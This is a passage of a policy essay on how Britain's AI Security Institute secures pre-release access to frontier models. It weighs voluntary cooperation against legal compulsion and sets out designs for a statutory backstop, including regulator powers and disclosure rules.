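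Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The figure may reflect the dates of those reports more than the length of the interruption, because AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The December tests are good evidence that AISI had access to OpenAI's models after the interruption, and Narayan's statement is good evidence for Google's, but the evidence that AISI regained access to Anthropic's unreleased models is the Telegraph's account.

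In Börzel's examples of external shadows, a multinational company behaves better abroad because its home government insists on certain standards. Here the developers' home government asked them to cooperate less with a foreign tester. The Politico report described a choice between turning AISI away and displeasing the Trump White House. Any British law was years away, whereas the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in a single evening in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had suggested that more such restrictions might follow the June order.

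Britain seems to have recovered its access through diplomacy. Narayan credited conversations with Washington and a long relationship built on trust, but added that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI was not using the threat of a law at the time. On the day Narayan spoke, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

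### What should happen when the threat of a law weakens?

A developer can cooperate for several reasons at once, so the question is how much each contributes. We can include the other reasons in the earlier inequality by adding the developer's gains from a test to what it saves by making a law less likely.

Suppose an ordinary test places a burden of 2 units on a developer, and a deep test, with safeguards off and full technical information, places a burden of 4 (the numbers are invented). AISI asks for the deep test but will accept the ordinary one if necessary. Three developers differ only in how much they gain from testing through useful results, reputation and staff satisfaction.

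| Developer's own gain from testing | Cooperation saves 3 by making a law less likely | It saves 1 | It saves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Deep test | Ordinary test | Ordinary test |
| 1.5 | Deep test | Ordinary test | No test |
| 0 | Ordinary test | No test | No test |

As the threat weakens, developers give shallower access before they withdraw it entirely, and those that gain least from testing withdraw first. The developer in the top row never withdraws, but it won't agree to a deep test without a threat. An institute could therefore keep all its agreements with enthusiastic developers and still lose the access it needs most.

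The other explanations make different predictions about who should withdraw and how:

| Main reason for cooperating | Who should withdraw first | How access should change |
|---|---|---|
| Useful results | Companies that can get equally good tests elsewhere | It shrinks where the institute's expertise isn't special |
| Fear of accidents | Companies with no recent incidents | It rises after an incident and fades as people forget |
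| Reputation | Companies whose customers don't ask about safety | Announced tests continue, but testers get less time or information |
| Staff opinion and norms | Companies whose safety-minded staff have left | It falls after departures or when rivals stop cooperating |
| Liability | Companies with little to fear from the courts | Testers may write down less |
| EU enforcement | Companies that don't sell in the EU | It falls towards what the EU requires |
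| Pressure from Washington | Companies with the most to lose from its anger | It can stop or resume within days |

Some of these predictions can be tested against what happened in Britain and the US. British access deepened as the bill was delayed, which counts against the threat of a domestic law as the main reason for cooperation. AISI's growing usefulness is a better explanation. The American record is less informative because outsiders don't know how deep CAISI's access was.

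In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, while OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra. If norms or staff opinion sustained cooperation, we would expect Anthropic to be among the last to withhold a model, since it has called for slower development and binding rules. Pressure from Washington explains this better, given Anthropic's earlier clashes with the administration. But this is one model from one company, and Anthropic had restricted the earlier Mythos models too, so it might have kept the newest one in the United States for a while without being asked.

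The sudden return of access in October also fits pressure from Washington, since neither AISI's usefulness nor the developers' reputations could have changed much in under three weeks. It is weaker evidence of why developers cooperate without that pressure.

Useful results and reputation are harder to separate as motives, because both lead a developer to accept tests even when the threat of regulation is low. They differ mainly out of public view, where a developer that wants useful results will give the testers enough time and information to produce them, while one that wants good publicity can stop once it has something to announce. AISI and CAISI could settle much of the question by publishing, for each model, the date they received it, how many days they had before release, and whether the safeguards were on. They would also have to record requests that a developer refused, which might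 make some developers less willing to cooperate.

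## Should the leverage be written into law?

Officials in London and Washington have obtained a lot from AI developers by asking, while a law or an executive order remained possible. Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should work this way. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defends governments' use of threats in some industries, and his essay on the subject drew a sharp reply.

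### The dispute over governing by threat

In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argues that the right way to regulate an industry depends on how settled it is. In a settled industry, officials can learn the facts and write rules. When a technology or business model is new, a formal rule may fix a bad guess in law for years, but if officials do nothing, companies will establish their habits without anyone representing the public. In new industries, Wu therefore recommends that officials tell companies what they want and warn of consequences, which they can withdraw if the warning proves mistaken.

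One of his examples is a speech that Michael Powell, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave in 2004. Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' right to use the applications they chose. The FCC had made no such rule. When a small telephone company, Madison River, allegedly blocked internet calls, the FCC opened an investigation, and the company soon settled and paid $15,000.

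Jerry Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, considers the same case an abuse. Madison River never conceded that the FCC had authority over the matter, and courts later found repeatedly that the FCC had no power to issue rules of this kind. A company that gives in to a threat never gets such a ruling, and one that wants to fight may not get one either. When companies sued over warning letters from the US drug regulator, the agency argued that the dispute wasn't ready for a court because a letter isn't a final decision.

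Brito also doubts that uncertainty is a reason to prefer threats. If officials know too little to write a good rule, they may also know too little to make a good threat, and a mistaken threat does harm because companies obey it. His main example is the maker of Buckyballs, a desk toy of small magnets. He says the US consumer product regulator drove the company out of business even though it had added warnings to its packaging. But children had swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines, which helps explain why officials wanted to act quickly.

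Finally, Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops, or begin to write a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary.

Frontier AI resembles the industries Wu had in mind. A testing law written in 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say, whereas some of AISI's most worrying results now come from agents that act on their own for long periods. But Wu was defending threats by agencies that enforce rules, and AISI doesn't enforce any. He also says a threat must include a warning of official action, and British ministers' vague remarks about legislation barely qualify.

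AISI can't easily follow Brito's advice to investigate first, because it has no power to demand documents. His criticism of threats therefore gives some support to a law giving a public body the power to investigate, although he doesn't discuss AI and is generally sceptical of regulators. His worry about the courts applies more directly to the United States. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation because the Pentagon had invoked two laws. When White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, they publicly cited no law, so OpenAI had no obvious decision to challenge in court.

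Álvarez Ugarte accepts that officials will keep making threats and wants to make them more visible. He examined 92 events from 2021 in the court record of *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit about government pressure on social media companies. Sixty-seven of them were emails, calls or meetings, which outsiders would normally never see. The US Supreme Court found the evidence in the case insufficient, and critics dispute the trial judge's account of it, so Álvarez Ugarte uses the record only to show how officials and companies communicate. He proposes that officials record these contacts and disclose them regularly, especially when the contacts may affect other people's rights or interests.

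The proposal suits AI testing well, because most agreements between developers and the two institutes are unpublished. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the research group AI Now Institute, points out that only the participating companies will know the details of the American framework for reviewing models before release. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are asking for too much or too little.

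A disclosure rule could cover what an institute asked for, when it asked and whether the company agreed, without revealing test results that might help an attacker. It could also increase the institutes' leverage by making refusals public. In 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to "publicly name" developers that didn't submit their models for testing, according to WiredGov. Naming them would cost almost nothing and need no new law, but a developer that could bear the embarrassment could still refuse.

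### Four designs for the institute

Governments could leave a testing institute as it is, establish it in law without giving it powers, give it a right of access to models, or make it the technical adviser to a separate regulator.

| Design | What the institute could do about a refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | Tell ministers | Ministers can also shrink or close it by announcement |
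| Establish it in law without powers | Tell ministers and perhaps the legislature | Developers can still refuse |
| Give it a right of access | Demand the model | Developers may treat its scientists as inspectors |
| Make it adviser to a regulator | Ask the regulator to act | A second body needs the same scarce experts |

#### Leaving it as it is

The British government agreed in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025), but it then delayed the bill. In a September letter to the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

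The case for waiting to legislate is reasonable, because AISI can change its tests whenever the technology changes and its access has mostly grown without a law. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Such disagreement is the harder problem, because it can arise even when a developer cooperates fully with the tests.

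#### Establishing it in law without powers

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* proposes that Congress permanently authorise the US institute, fund it properly and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Some bills now before Congress would establish it by statute. This would make the institute harder to abolish and could protect its staff from political pressure, which is a real concern because the institute lost one director after four days. Developers could still refuse a test as easily as before, but they would have more reason to build a good relationship with the institute if they expected to deal with it for years.

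The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper recommended something similar for Britain. It advised the government to make AISI an independent body, at arm's length from ministers and focused on science, and to resist calls to turn it into a regulator. The paper also opposed creating a new regulator for all uses of AI, because existing regulators already cover many of the harms. It recommended giving those regulators the money, expertise and powers they lacked.

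Two of the paper's six co-authors were researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, which says the paper was developed with contributors from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI. The companies that train frontier models had an interest in keeping their tester from becoming their regulator. But the co-authors came from universities and the Tony Blair Institute, and according to a note, co-authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point. In 2026, MPs on the business committee concluded that the regulator should be separate from AISI, so support for this separation doesn't depend on the companies' interests.

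#### Giving it a right of access

A right of access would oblige developers to provide a model for testing but leave them free to release it afterwards. It would be a smaller step than licensing, which requires developers to get permission. ControlAI wants licensing, with AISI as the independent regulator.

The law would have to specify which models it covered, how early developers must provide them and for how long. It would also have to cover versions with reduced safeguards and the technical information that testers need. Otherwise, a developer could comply by supplying only the finished product the day before launch. The law would also need a penalty for refusing. If AISI imposed the penalty itself, its scientists would be asking for help from engineers at a company that AISI could fine.

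#### Advising a separate regulator

The business committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. At a hearing in October, it had taken evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Developers told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But according to SCL's account of the findings, the companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them.

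The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

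This division would make it matter less that many of AISI's senior staff used to work for the companies it tests, because a separate regulator would decide whether a model may go on sale. AISI's scientists could also report that they were unsure about a risk and leave the regulator to decide what to do. But the regulator would need its own experts to understand the evidence, and AISI already competes with AI companies for them.

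The Tony Blair Institute had accepted in 2024 that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, but noted a debate about whether to create one soon or wait, since safety standards were still immature. Both proposals would therefore keep AISI out of enforcement. They differ mainly on how urgently Britain needs another body to do it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers a much wider range of AI. The committee's MPs and peers were concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, as well as the most capable models. Their 20 recommendations would put duties on both developers and the organisations that use AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

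The committee wants a single independent oversight body with a statutory basis. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that this body would set codes of practice and could impose sanctions, with lighter duties for low-risk systems and a ban on some uses, such as subliminal techniques. *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), adds that the body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

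The three lawyers warn that one body might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Lord Harper, a member of the previous Conservative government, also opposed a single AI regulator in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He preferred that existing regulators apply common principles. These objections are stronger against the human rights committee's proposal than against the business committee's. An existing medical regulator can judge an AI system that reads scans, but no British regulator specialises in assessing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon.

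### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

At present, an engineer at an AI company can informally tell an AISI tester that a safeguard looks weak. If the tester's findings could lead to a fine or a delayed launch, the company's lawyers might want to approve that conversation first. AISI would still receive everything the law required, but it could lose the hints and unfinished work that help testers decide what to test.

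An unfinished bill gives developers a reason to offer more than the minimum. Passing the bill removes that reason and, if the worry about candour is right, also gives developers a reason to withhold information.

AISI has a lot to lose if this is right. OpenAI and Anthropic have let its testers study their safeguards from the inside and switch off their cyber classifiers. A statute could require both, but only if lawmakers knew in advance that testers would want them.

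The objection can also overstate how candid companies are under the present arrangement. Former employees told the business committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns, so the committee wants legal protection for whistleblowers. Companies that expect lawsuits already have a motive to be careful about what they write down. But a developer that values AISI's results will want to help the testers find flaws whether or not a law requires the test.

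Nobody has measured how much candour AISI would lose. The nearest evidence is Short and Toffel's study of American factories, which partly supports both sides. Factories kept their promises more often under heavy inspection but less often after an explicit threat. Compliance with pollution law may also be a poor guide to whether engineers speak freely to scientists.

### How a statutory backstop could work

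Parliament could preserve much of the voluntary relationship by creating a power to require access that the regulator would use only if a developer refused a reasonable request. Álvarez Ugarte links threats of regulation to the work of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties when persuasion fails. Companies respond to persuasion partly because they know penalties can follow.

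Suppose a developer loses 4 units of value by agreeing to a deep test, with safeguards off and full technical information (the numbers are again invented). If the developer refuses and the regulator orders the test, the developer loses the same 4 plus another 3 from a delayed British launch and bad publicity. The expected loss from refusing is therefore 7 times the chance of an order. If that chance is 0.8, the expected loss is 5.6 and the developer cooperates, but if it is 0.5, the expected loss is 3.5 and the developer refuses. The developer cooperates only if the chance is above about 0.57. That is high, but the regulator can act without a new vote in Parliament and can single out the company that refused.

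The regulator's power also has to cover the deep test. If the regulator could order only an ordinary test costing 2, the developer could offer that and safely refuse the rest. A power that covers less than AISI needs would lead developers to do only the legal minimum, as critics of compulsion predict.

#### What would trigger it?

Ministers never brought Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act, a penalty for the press, into force. This shows the danger of letting ministers decide when such a measure takes effect. A backstop for AI should therefore take effect as soon as the act that creates it does, and someone less exposed to lobbying than ministers should decide when to use it.

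The law could make an order the default. AISI would request access in writing and notify the regulator if the developer hadn't provided it within, say, 14 days. The regulator would then have to issue an order or publish its reasons for not issuing one, so doing nothing would no longer be the easiest option. AISI might still hesitate to report a company whose help it needed the following month, so the act could require it to notify the regulator of every missed deadline.

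A company may cooperate until something goes wrong, so a refusal shouldn't be the only trigger. The regulator could also order a test after a serious incident or a material change of the kind that would trigger a new assessment under the business committee's plan.

The act could also meet some of the scholars' concerns. A right of appeal would give a developer the court hearing that Brito thinks threats deny it, and publishing each order would provide some of the openness that Álvarez Ugarte wants. Parliament could avoid the outdated rules that worry Wu by putting the list of tests and covered models in secondary legislation that expires every two years unless ministers renew it.

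The act might need to protect companies that are candid with AISI. It could forbid the regulator to fine a company for a flaw that the company had voluntarily disclosed to AISI, while still allowing the regulator to delay a dangerous release. This would help only partly, because a delay can cost a developer far more than a fine.

#### Would it work on developers based abroad?

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, which the business committee describes as beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. A British regulator would find it hard to enforce an order against a laboratory in San Francisco. But Parliament can set conditions for selling to British customers, wherever the seller is. The simplest condition would bar a developer from launching a covered model in Britain until AISI has had the agreed time to test it.

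The value of the British market limits how much this threat can achieve. If Britain provided 5% of a developer's income, the developer could avoid the law by giving up that income, and might do so if the test threatened its sales elsewhere.

Developers may also doubt that ministers would enforce the condition. The business committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A government hoping for growth on that scale would be reluctant to keep the best models from British companies for months. A threat to delay a launch by two weeks, or to refuse to buy an untested model for the public sector, would be more believable. A modest penalty that developers expect the government to use gives AISI more leverage than a ban they don't expect it to enforce.

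Pressure from a developer's own government is harder to overcome. In September 2026, the White House reportedly wanted new models kept from AISI. If a British regulator had ordered access then, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to displease one of the two governments, and the US government could do them more harm. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan instead worked to keep AISI's access by talking with the US government and developers, including at a royal gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly.

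British law could reduce the conflict by not fining a developer while its own government prevented it from giving AISI access, but still delaying the British launch until AISI had tested the model. This would have achieved nothing with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which had no British launch to delay because only American organisations could use it, though a model that is good at hacking can threaten British computers from anywhere.

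Open-weight models from abroad pose a different problem, because an order to withdraw one comes too late once people have copied it. If the developer has no British business and doesn't want any, the regulator has little to threaten it with before the release.

Agreements with other governments could fill some of these gaps. The business committee wants ministers to publish within three months their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access and high-risk releases. But it says safeguards at home shouldn't wait for a treaty. Some developers may support such rules. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK.

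A domestic backstop would also give Britain something to offer in these negotiations. Britain could agree to accept an American test in place of its own if AISI took part and received the full results. Developers would then prepare for one test instead of two, and the US government would have less reason to object to British access. It would still have to trust AISI with American companies' unreleased models, and no British law can make it do so.
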